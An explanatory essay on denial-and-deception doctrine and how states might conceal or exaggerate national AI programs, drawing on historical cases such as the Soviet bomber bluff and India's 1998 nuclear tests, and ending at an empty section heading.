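# Denial and deception doctrine and the concealment of state AI programs

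## What denial and deception mean, and what an AI program has to hide

Intelligence services use the term "denial and deception" for a state's efforts to control what its rivals know about it. Denial means blocking information that would reveal the truth, and deception means planting or selecting information so that rivals believe something false. Commanders have done both since antiquity, and in the twentieth century governments extended the practice to entire weapons programs. States could also use it to conceal artificial intelligence (AI) programs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways of checking compliance with a future AI treaty, and assumes that one party is trying to hide computing facilities or AI development from the others. How well the old techniques would work for such a state depends on what an AI program has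 to hide and how a rival could find it.

### Denial, deception and the cover story

Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, define denial as the attempt to block information that an opponent could use to learn some truth, and deception as a nation's effort to make an adversary believe something untrue. They call either one strategic when it directly affects a nation's fortunes, so its targets are people such as heads of state, cabinet members and senior commanders.

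James Bruce, who spent half of his 24-year intelligence career on the subject, gives a slightly wider definition in a 2020 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He says the information a deceiver feeds to a rival can be false, misleading, or "true but tailored". A government can therefore deceive without lying, by letting a rival see only the facts that suggest a wrong conclusion.

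A case from Germany shows why denial and deception usually go together. The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany an air force after the First World War. In the late 1920s the country had "Advertising Squadrons", whose stated business was skywriting. Godson and Wirtz identify them as the first operational units of the reborn German air force. Denial alone would have failed, because nobody can hide an aeroplane flying over a town. Skywriting supplied a cover story, an innocent explanation for activity that a rival can see. The story would last only as long as outsiders did not learn what else the squadrons were for, so Germany also needed denial to keep that purpose secret.

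A cover story can work even if rivals do not believe it. The Allied commission that inspected German disarmament from 1920 to 1926 knew of violations, but it accepted mundane explanations because it lacked convincing evidence that the violations were systematic. When the commission finished, a British inspector, Commander Fanshawe, told his German counterpart that nothing the German had said was true, and thanked him for saying it so cleverly that the inspectors were "in a position to believe you". Godson and Wirtz conclude that governments without the political will to act will settle for a palatable explanation.

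*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA's research office, defines deception as deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver has three goals, which are to shape what the target believes, to change what the target does as a result, and to benefit from that action. Daniel and Herbig think success should be measured by the benefit, though historians often credit a deception with success once the target believes it. The same measure applies to AI. A government might convince every rival that its AI program was years behind and gain nothing, if the rivals would have acted the same way anyway.

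### Hiding and showing, confusing and misleading

Barton Whaley, an American scholar, developed the best-known classification of deception from examples in war and stage magic, with advice from diplomats, con artists, poker players and football quarterbacks. According to the summary in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), Whaley held that every deception has two parts, hiding the real and showing the false, and that each takes three forms. Grant and Henderson, in *Evaluating Deception Theories for Applicability to Cyber Operations* (2025), explain the forms as follows.

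| Part | Form | What the deceiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the real | Masking | Screens the thing, or blends it into its background |
| Hiding the real | Repackaging | Gives the thing the outward signs of something else |
| Hiding the real | Dazzling | Breaks up the pattern of signs by which an observer would recognise the thing |
| Showing the false | Mimicking | Makes one object resemble another by copying its signs |
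| Showing the false | Inventing | Creates a false object from scratch |
| Showing the false | Decoying | Offers a more conspicuous object that competes for attention |

The Advertising Squadrons combined repackaging with mimicking, because a military unit took on the outward signs of a commercial one. Whaley claimed that the nine possible pairings cover every deception, and he tested the claim by sorting an exhaustive list of magic tricks, all of which fitted. The National Research Council cautioned that nobody had yet checked whether other people using his scheme would classify the same tricks the same way. The nine pairings are probably best treated as a vocabulary. The basic split between hiding the real and showing the false has lasted better and has entered professional training. A 2005 newsletter of the US National Security Agency, made public in The Intercept's *Learn How Our Adversaries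 ‘Hide the Real, Show the False’* (2018), advertised a course that equated denial with hiding the real and deception with showing the false.

Daniel and Herbig sort deceptions by their effect on the target. Some increase ambiguity by presenting several plausible stories that the target cannot choose among, so it puts off a decision or spreads its forces thinly to cover every possibility. Their example is Plan Barclay, the deception that accompanied the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943. The British suggested other landing places around the Mediterranean and staged two elaborate postponements of the fake invasions. Later German testimony indicates confusion about both the place and the date.

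Other deceptions reduce ambiguity by making one wrong answer look right. Germany could not hide the troops it massed on the Soviet border before attacking in June 1941, so it passed them off as part of an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. It also exploited Stalin's expectation of an ultimatum before any attack. In Whaley's words, this left Stalin "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

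Misleading a target can achieve more than confusing it, but it is hard to do completely because prudent commanders keep something in reserve for possibilities they think unlikely. Daniel and Herbig therefore treat the outcomes as a continuum, and they observe that an attempt to mislead often produces only confusion when the target declines to commit itself. Confusion can still be useful. A state that cannot persuade rivals that its AI program is small may still leave them unsure how large it is.

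Similar ideas appear outside Western writing. The Soviet Union planned concealment, decoys and disinformation as a single activity called maskirovka. Chinese military authors had debated similar choices many centuries earlier, as Ralph Sawyer, a translator of the Chinese military classics, describes in the same 2020 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*. One school advised a commander to be "formless", displaying no identifiable characteristics, so that the enemy would have to prepare against everything at once. The other preferred active deception because it let the commander steer the enemy.

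Sawyer also tells a story that fits neither school neatly. In 200 AD a patrol captured a genuine message from the camp of the general Cao Cao, urgently requesting provisions. Denial had failed, and Cao Cao's army was badly outnumbered. But an adviser persuaded the enemy commander, Yuan Shao, that Cao Cao must have planted the message, given his reputation for trickery. Yuan Shao held off and later lost.

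### What a campaign needs

Godson and Wirtz list four things that help a campaign of denial and deception succeed. One is a coherent plan, which sets out in advance how the target should behave and how the deception will bring that about. The planners also have to predict what the target will do if the deception fails, and they are prone to wishful thinking about this. Godson and Wirtz cite the Soviet leaders of 1962, who misjudged the consequences of hiding their missile deployment to Cuba. Many ministries have to follow the plan, since a single press article or public statement inconsistent with the cover story can undo it.

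The deceiver also needs to understand the target's strategic culture, meaning its history, its bureaucratic habits, and what its officials already find plausible. And it needs channels to carry the false picture to those officials. People tend to trust what they think they discovered by accident, so Godson and Wirtz regard diplomats, academics and business travellers as especially convincing channels.

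Their remaining requirement is feedback, meaning information about whether the target believes the story. Without it, a government may base a policy on a deception that has fooled nobody. But a review of 18 studies of deception in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator points out that a target who discovers the scheme can use the feedback channel to deceive the deceiver.

Despite this demanding list, deception seems to have a good record. Godson and Wirtz report that Whaley surveyed 230 campaigns and put the success rate at 83 percent. It is unclear how far to trust that figure, since historians have little evidence of deceptions that failed without anyone noticing. Most of the classic cases also come from wartime, when a deception may have to last only a few weeks or months, whereas a state hiding an AI program might need to maintain one for years.

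### How a rival finds out

A channel is any route by which information reaches a rival, and intelligence agencies organise themselves around channels. *What is Intelligence?*, a guide from ODNI, the office that oversees the US agencies, sorts the main channels by type. Imagery consists of pictures made with visible light, radar or other sensors, usually from satellites or aircraft. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from electronic emissions such as radar signals. Human sources include spies, but military attachés and other officials who work openly do most of this collecting. Open sources are anything the public can read or buy, such as newspapers, scientific journals and commercial databases.

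Wasil and colleagues add two channels that are important for AI. Trade records, especially customs data, can reveal a surge of specialised hardware into a region with no declared use for it. Financial records can reveal large or unusual purchases of the same hardware. Wasil and colleagues also discuss estimating a site's activity from its electricity use, and offering rewards and protection to insiders who report what they know.

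Arms-control treaties refer to satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing as "national technical means". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that each side will not interfere with the other's national technical means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that spying can work without the suspected state's cooperation, an advantage over most treaty inspections, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts.

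A deceiver can also use any of these routes to feed a rival misleading evidence. This gets harder as the number of routes grows, because the false picture has to be consistent across satellite photographs, intercepted calls and customs data. CIA researchers named this rule after Reginald Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer in the Second World War, who had found that forgeries were easier to catch with several independent methods than with one.

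### Chips, training runs and models

An AI model is a computer program that developers produce through a training run rather than by writing it line by line. A training run is a computation, often lasting weeks or months, that adjusts the program to fit enormous amounts of data. Training relies on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers install by the thousand in data centers, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling equipment. The processing power of these chips is called compute.

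Analysts measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps it takes. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 of them, according to Wasil and colleagues. A common unit for a facility's computing power is the H100-equivalent, the power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and complete a run of 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about a month.

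A finished model is a very large file of numbers. The developer can offer it to the public, or keep it unreleased and use or test it internally. Running an existing model for users also takes chips and power, so a busy data center is not necessarily training anything.

### Four things to find out

A rival will want to know how much compute a state's AI program has. Of the things it wants to know, this is the most physical, and most of the channels provide evidence about it. Chips come from factories and cross borders, and data centers give off heat that infrared sensors can detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts total production at 20.2 million chips and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. But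 a chip count doesn't show what the chips are being used for. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside a data center would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

The program also has to hide what its researchers have discovered. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress. An algorithm (a method for getting more out of the same chips and data) can exist as a few pages of notes or in somebody's head, so satellite images won't reveal it. A rival has to rely on human sources, intercepted messages and whatever the researchers publish. It can also look for indirect evidence by monitoring the compute that researchers need to test their ideas and the few people able to push the frontier forward. Monitoring those people may become less useful, because the same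 paper predicts that AI will automate much of the research.

An AI program can also hide what its best model can do. Outsiders can test a public model, but for an unreleased one they have to rely on people who have used it, on stolen files, or on inference from the compute that went into it. That inference is imprecise, since a discovery that a rival has not heard about could make a model much stronger than its compute would suggest. A rival could therefore know how many chips a state has and still have a poor idea of what its best model can do.

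A state's intentions for its AI program are the hardest thing for a rival to learn. Sawyer opens his article with a line from the *Guanzi*, a Chinese text he dates to the fifth century BC: "Knowing capability is not as good as knowing intentions." A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the chips, the power bills and the model itself would look the same in both cases. Intentions may exist only in the minds of a few leaders, who can change them overnight. A rival has to judge them mostly from what those leaders say and write, which is also the easiest evidence for them to falsify. Germany exploited this in 1941, when it left its troops on the Soviet border in plain view and used a cover story to misrepresent their purpose.

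## Why a state would understate or exaggerate its AI progress

A government that understates its AI progress usually fears how a rival would respond to the truth. The rival might sabotage the program with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, bomb its data centers. It might tighten export controls, which limit the chips and chipmaking machines its companies can sell abroad, and this would soon hurt a program that relies on imported chips. Or it might start a crash program of its own and eliminate the government's lead.

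Exaggerating AI progress makes sense when a government wants others to react. A state that appears far ahead in AI may deter an attack or get better terms in a negotiation. It may also gain prestige with its own citizens and with countries that are deciding whose technology to buy. Apparent success attracts money from investors and finance ministries. AI companies want that money even when their governments would prefer silence, so a rival state may see exaggerated claims that no government planned.

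The same circumstances can give a state reason to understate its AI progress or to exaggerate it. A country under export controls has reason to hide how well it is doing, so that the exporter doesn't close the remaining loopholes. But it could also exaggerate its progress in the hope that the exporter will decide the controls have failed and drop them. The choice depends on the country's guess about how the exporter will react.

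### When states reveal secret capabilities

Armed forces face a similar choice about whether to reveal secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike a new tank, may stop working once an opponent knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret because the Soviets could have responded by making the submarines harder to hear. When a spy ring revealed this, the Soviets did respond, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their ability to track the submarines.

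A secret AI capability deters nobody. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, and the Americans find out only after one of their generals has ordered an attack. If a government merely announces that it has a secret capability, its rival will suspect a bluff. A demonstration is more convincing, but it may also show the rival how to build a defence.

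Green and Long suggest that whether a state should reveal a capability depends on how unique it is and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt the Soviet military's command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly cheaply, so the Americans had strong reason to keep the program secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration instead released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. This exposed an American listening capability, but a fairly ordinary one, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist the expensive changes needed to block it.

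In a longer article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long tested these two criteria against the history of American antisubmarine warfare and found that they fit. Most earlier scholars had held that states gain little by revealing clandestine capabilities. Green and Long think a long peacetime rivalry changes this because it gives a state years to benefit from looking strong. The state can also influence its rival's spending. War on the Rocks cites the American unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as an example of a disclosure that can push an adversary into wasting resources.

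A state may also be able to reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have done this with stealth technology in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends the same approach and notes that appearances matter a lot in peacetime. Soviet warships, which carried their missiles and antennas on deck, looked more formidable than American ships that were superior but kept their missiles inside the hull.

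AI is unusually well suited to revealing a capability without revealing how it was built, because a developer can let outsiders use a model, or publish its test results, while keeping the model's files and training method secret. Under Green and Long's criteria, the case for disclosing other parts of an AI program varies. If a model has found a flaw in a rival's software, the finding is worth hiding because the rival can repair the flaw once it knows. A large stock of chips still works after a rival has counted it, although the rival now has a target. A rival that learns how an algorithm works can also copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this danger of spreading technology in *Correspondence*, an exchange about Green and Long's article.

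### Why a strong state might feign weakness

In autumn 1950 the United States had to decide whether to push its war against North Korea toward the Chinese border. It judged that China would probably stay out, partly because China had made none of the obvious preparations for a major war. In late November American commanders estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid by day, and any soldier who kept moving while an aircraft was overhead risked being shot by his own officers. Their counterattack defeated the United Nations offensive.

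In *Feigning Weakness* (2010), Slantchev asks why China hid an army that might have deterred the Americans if they had seen it. Most theories of crisis bargaining imply that a strong state should show its strength by doing something too costly or risky for a weak state to imitate. Slantchev points out that the state also has to consider what happens if bargaining fails. It wants to look strong during negotiations but weak when the fighting starts.

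In Slantchev's mathematical model, one state makes a demand and the other accepts or refuses. If the second state refuses, the two go to war, and it must decide beforehand whether to pay for extra preparations. It infers from a large demand that the first state is strong, so it prepares. Slantchev shows that a strong state will therefore sometimes make the same modest demand a weak state would, accepting worse terms in return for the chance of fighting an unprepared enemy. The absence of threats or shows of force is therefore poor evidence of weakness.

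In the model, raising the value of deception can also make a strong state feign weakness less often, because the opponent takes precautions more readily and the deception succeeds less often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the opponent considers extra preparations as bad as losing 15 percentage points of its chance of winning. Preparing would improve that chance by 30 points against a strong state but by only 5 against a weak one. The opponent should then prepare if it thinks the probability of facing a strong state is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15. If higher stakes raise the benefit of preparing against a strong state to 45 points, the threshold drops to 25 percent. If the opponent starts out 60 percent sure that it faces a strong state, then under Slantchev's formula the strong state feigns weakness 44 percent of the time in the first case and 22 percent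 in the second.

For AI, an unprepared opponent would be one that had not started a crash program or secured its networks. A state that expected to reach a decisive lead soon would have a strong reason to hide its progress until then. The analogy is loose, because AI rivals don't face a single ultimatum followed by war. But analysts should still be wary of taking a state's silence about its AI program as evidence that the program is weak.

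### The Soviet bomber and missile bluffs

The Soviet Union exaggerated its strength for much of the 1950s. In the May Day parade of 1954 it showed a single Bison, its new long-range jet bomber. A year later American observers saw as many as ten flying in formation at the rehearsals. The *NSC Briefing* (1955), written for the US National Security Council, concluded that the program was "substantially more advanced" than analysts had thought. They had not expected series production to begin until the third quarter of 1955, and had predicted only 50 heavy jet bombers in service by mid-1957.

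The Soviets also courted attention. CIA's *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (1955) describes Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto who called an American air display "obsolete" and told the world to watch for "something new" at the coming Aviation Day show in Moscow. In the usual account of that show, bombers flew past the crowd, circled back out of sight and flew past again. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an agency history, reports that the resulting fear of a "bomber gap" was later attributed to this deception. The history also helps explain why the deception worked. Moscow guarded the details of its strategic programs more closely than almost anything else, so analysts had little to check the display against. A state that exaggerated its AI progress would need the same kind of secrecy.

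In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House used the photographs to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. It could not tell the public why, because the flights were secret, and the controversy continued.

A larger scare followed in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then launched Sputnik, the first satellite. These real achievements made the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about his missile forces more credible. In August 1958, US intelligence credited the Soviets with the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) examines how Soviet leaders tried to use this impression of strength politically,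 and how far their threats exceeded their actual capabilities.

John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. He was drawing on official estimates that the intelligence agencies later revised downward, as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains. Satellite photographs eventually settled the question, and Kennedy learned from 1961 estimates that the gap was a myth, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

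By then the United States was building missiles faster. The Naval Submarine League attributes this to Sputnik, the mistaken belief in a missile gap and Khrushchev's "intemperate pronouncements", and says the buildup was in full swing by the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Daniel and Herbig propose judging a deception by how much it benefits the deceiver. Many Americans believed the missile bluff, but it did badly by that measure because it helped produce a larger American arsenal, which Soviet forces then had to match.

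It is hard to say how much of that buildup the bluff caused. Sputnik would have alarmed Americans without any boasting, and the Air Force and Kennedy's campaign had their own reasons to emphasize the threat. The Soviets also may not have planned all of it. Weapons and Warfare raises the possibility that they were partly swept along by speculation in the Western press. Still, such a bluff can appeal to the weaker side. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls it "deterrence on the cheap". A state that is behind in AI might make the same calculation, and would run the same risk of spurring a richer rival to spend more.

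### When silence stops reassuring

Hiding progress can also provoke a rival. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing, and the two stay at peace. If the rival might miss it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything. The United States made such a mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

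Much depends on the rival's confidence in its own intelligence agencies, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a decisive AI program, and will act if its estimate is above 10 percent. That threshold makes sense if missing a real program would do the rival ten times as much harm as acting. Its agencies would raise an alarm 70 percent of the time if the program existed and 10 percent of the time if it did not.

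If the agencies report nothing, the rival lowers its estimate of the chance that a program exists from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and so it holds back. In 100 such situations, 20 would involve a program and 80 would not. The agencies would miss 6 of the 20 programs and correctly stay silent in 72 of the other 80 cases. A program would therefore exist in 6 of the 78 cases in which they reported nothing.

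Suppose instead that the state has become good at concealment, so that the agencies would catch a real program only 30 percent of the time. They would miss 14 of the 20 programs. Of the 86 cases in which they find nothing, 14, or about 16 percent, would involve a hidden program. If the rival knows how good the concealment is, it acts even though its agencies have found nothing.

| The state's concealment | Chance the rival acts if there is a program | Chance the rival acts if there is no program |
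|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 10% |
| Improved, and the rival has not noticed | 30% | 10% |
| Improved, and the rival knows | 100% | 100% |

Better concealment therefore helps a state with a program only until the rival learns that the concealment has improved. After that, the state is worse off than if it had never improved it. A state with no program suffers even more, since its chance of being a target rises from 10 percent to certainty. With these numbers, the tipping point is a detection rate of 60 percent, below which the rival's estimate stays above its threshold even when it detects nothing.

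A rival acts on its own estimate of how likely it is to detect a hidden program, so a reputation for concealment can do harm even if it is undeserved. Cao Cao's reputation for trickery saved his army because doubt made his enemy wait. A rival that fears losing an AI race, however, may respond to the same kind of doubt by attacking. A state with nothing to hide could try to reassure the rival by letting it see more, but the state's record of concealment would give the rival a reason to distrust what it was shown.

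The example is much simpler than real cases, because intelligence agencies rarely know their own detection rates and a government probably has several thresholds. Ten percent may be enough to justify tighter export controls or more spending on its own program, but it seems far too low to justify a missile strike on a nuclear power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal for keeping the peace between AI rivals depends heavily on their ability to see each other's programs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, and expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project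 that seemed to be getting close, and if every state expected this, none would try to race ahead.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished its AI project instead of retaliating after an attack. It therefore needs to know when the rival is close to finishing.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that a state could know how far a rival's AI program has advanced. He argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, relies too much on chips, compute and data centers as signs of progress, when a better algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with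 a strong model that it had developed comparatively cheaply. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow, and work spread over many laboratories is harder to watch. The spying that MAIM requires could itself start a crisis, because a state that finds a spy in its laboratory can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

Arnold expects states to make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is seeing a program that doesn't exist. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. A false negative is missing a program that does exist, and under MAIM's assumptions, a state that makes this mistake could lose its independence. If each side fears false negatives more, each has a reason to strike early, and to strike even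 earlier because it expects the other to reason the same way.

MAIM also gives states a reason to deceive. Arnold notes that China could rationally spread false information to make itself look less advanced, because looking advanced would invite sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a version of this for the United States, which could harden its AI projects, promise massive retaliation for any attack, and make it hard for an enemy to judge how far American AI had come. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. The strategy relies on the enemy having a high threshold for acting. They think China's leaders might well have one, and might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

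Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would carry this danger, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. In their view, MAIM adds measures to contain it. States would discuss which activities they could not tolerate and agree on ways to verify what their rivals were doing. They would also set out an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses, so that a suspicious state would have options short of a major attack.

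Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react. They also argue that the data centers involved are too large and too hot to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI laboratories is so lax that foreign intelligence services can learn what they need.

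They are probably right that the visibility problem would exist without MAIM, but they are less convincing on whether MAIM could work despite it. Rivals can locate the chips by finding a large, hot data center, but a recursion is defined by a change in who does the research, which would be hard to see from outside. To detect that change, rivals would need spies or inspectors. Lax security helps the spies for now, but laboratories have good reasons to improve it. Inspections would require agreements that MAIM is supposed to encourage, so they can't be assumed at the outset.

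If a state refuses transparency and hardens its projects even after its rivals have begun to escalate, Hendrycks and Khoja would treat this as ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. The rival in the worked example reasons similarly, acting because it knows it can't see what the other state is doing. The risk of such a response gives states a real incentive to be open. But a state might also lock down its laboratories to keep thieves and terrorists from stealing a model, and a rival could easily mistake that for preparation to race ahead. Verification would help by raising the detection rate, so that finding nothing would again be reassuring.

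In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They suggest making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. In the worked example, these measures would raise the threshold. A state that could survive being second might tolerate a 16 percent chance of a hidden program, so its rivals' secrecy would be less likely to start a war.

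### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed how officials might react to intelligence about a rival's AI program. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the US president under the guidance of a simulated National Security Advisor. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later they heard that a leading American company had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI and wanted direct government support.

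Participants recognised that they had to judge whether the claims in both pieces of news were true. China's 12-month timeline implied a claim about its researchers' abilities, and the American company had an obvious interest in its own announcement. Participants wanted the government to be able to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Rich Girven of RAND lists credible technical verification among the common themes of the six runs.

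Participants' recommendations depended on what they already believed about AI. Those who saw a large advantage in being first favoured a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. They often proposed more investment, looser energy regulation, or access to sensitive government data for AI companies. Others put more weight on the safety risks and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

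A false report of a Chinese program might have drawn many of the same responses, just as the missile gap did. A state that exaggerated its progress to deter the United States could instead speed up the American program, and officials who bypassed the usual procedures would have less time to discover the bluff. But six short exercises are weak evidence of how a real administration would behave, since it would have months of reporting and its own experts to consult.

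The scenario also gave participants a clear statement of China's intentions, which real analysts lack. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes China's approach to AGI as a "messy and still-developing mix". It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never.

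## How India hid its 1998 nuclear tests from satellites

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices under the desert at Pokhran, an army range about 100 km from the Pakistani border, and two days later it exploded two more. American intelligence agencies gave no warning, even though American satellites had been photographing the range for years and India's new government had campaigned on a promise of nuclear weapons. Accounts of how India hid the tests come mostly from proud Indian participants and embarrassed American officials, who disagree on several points.

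### The photograph of 1995

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it a peaceful explosive. Its scientists later pressed several prime ministers to let them test again, and in late 1995 Narasimha Rao let them prepare a test but did not authorise it. American satellites saw the preparations. Burr (2013), who edited a collection of declassified records for the National Security Archive in Washington, describes how hard the pictures were to read, and one email described the scene as "clear as mud". Analysts were tracking the cables that would carry measurements out of the test shaft. In the pictures, a thick cable became two smaller ones, and then the cables looked different again, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed them from another angle.

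Frank Wisner, the American ambassador, protested by showing Rao's principal secretary a satellite photograph of the site and warning that a test would backfire. The New York Times published the story on 15 December, and President Clinton telephoned Rao. India's foreign minister denied any plan to test, and no test took place.

But the protest also gave India an idea of what the satellites could see. Clark (2021), co-author of a textbook on deception, thinks India came away with an excellent understanding of the signs that imagery analysts relied on. In *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, Best (1998) says only that India may have gained some insight. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who later investigated the failure, said the United States "probably did suffer a little bit" from the disclosure. But he did not regard the disclosure as a mistake, because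 he thought it had probably averted a test.

American officials drew a lesson from 1995 that later misled them. *Learning to Think the Unthinkable* (Fair, 2005) recounts that they took the foreign minister's denial as a sign that Rao had really decided against testing, because testing after such a statement would have ruined his credibility. They were right that time. In May 1996 Atal Bihari Vajpayee of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) approved tests during his 12-day government, then withdrew his approval. In October 1996 satellites photographed another round of preparations, and according to the Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998) India had cleared the site by mid-December. By 1998 analysts had watched India prepare to test several times and stop each time. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) suggests that India's retreat in 1995 helped convince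 them that it would not test in 1998 either.

### Hiding the work at Pokhran

Vajpayee returned to power on 19 March 1998. The next day he told his senior scientists to be ready, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state*, which draws partly on a history by the journalist Raj Chengappa. The Archive dates his go-ahead to 9 April, while Fair dates it to 8 April. The scientists then needed only about a month, because the army had prepared the three main test shafts in the 1980s.

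The crews timed their work to avoid the satellites. A photographic satellite in low orbit passes over a given place at times that anyone tracking it can calculate, and India, which ran its own imaging satellites, had people who could do this. Indian officials told Geospatial World's *Pokharan ’98* that engineers and scientists moved when the American satellites were elsewhere and stayed under cover when they were overhead. By the same account, the satellites were photographing Pokhran only once every six to 24 hours because Washington did not expect a test. The crews also did much of the work at night, when ordinary cameras see little. Neither measure could completely prevent the United States from getting images, because it also had two radar imaging satellites, and radar works in the dark and through dust.

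Many accounts partly credit the weather. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told lawmakers that India had deliberately chosen the season of sandstorms. Geospatial World adds that the wind erased tyre tracks and that the summer heat made warm machinery harder for infrared sensors to pick out. The Nuclear Weapon Archive instead attributes the date to scheduling. The scientists needed 30 days, India's president was abroad until 10 May, and 11 May was the earliest day that suited everyone. The heat would also have hindered infrared sensors mainly during the day, when the crews were doing less. The sandstorms may well have helped, but India probably did not plan around them.

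By dawn the site had to look as it had the evening before. Imagery analysts find activity largely by comparing pictures of the same place, so the army engineers returned heavy machines to the same parking spots, shaped piles of dug sand like the local dunes, and replanted vegetation over buried cables. Chand (2020), a signals officer who took part, adds in *SHAKTI 98* that the engineer regiment kept up its normal routine of drills, cricket matches and Sunday brunches. The engineers also hung camouflage netting over at least one shaft, though the Nuclear Weapon Archive points out that the netting might itself have attracted attention if the shaft had stood uncovered for almost two decades.

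The earlier false alarms also helped India hide the tests. Fair notes that activity at Pokhran was already fairly intense before the decision to test, so a small increase was hard to detect. In a hypothetical example, an analyst puts the chance of a test at 10 percent and then sees a photograph of crews at work. If the site looks busy 90 percent of the time before a test and 10 percent of the time otherwise, the analyst's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If the site looks busy 80 percent of the time even when no test is coming, the estimate should rise only to 11 percent.

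### Keeping people quiet

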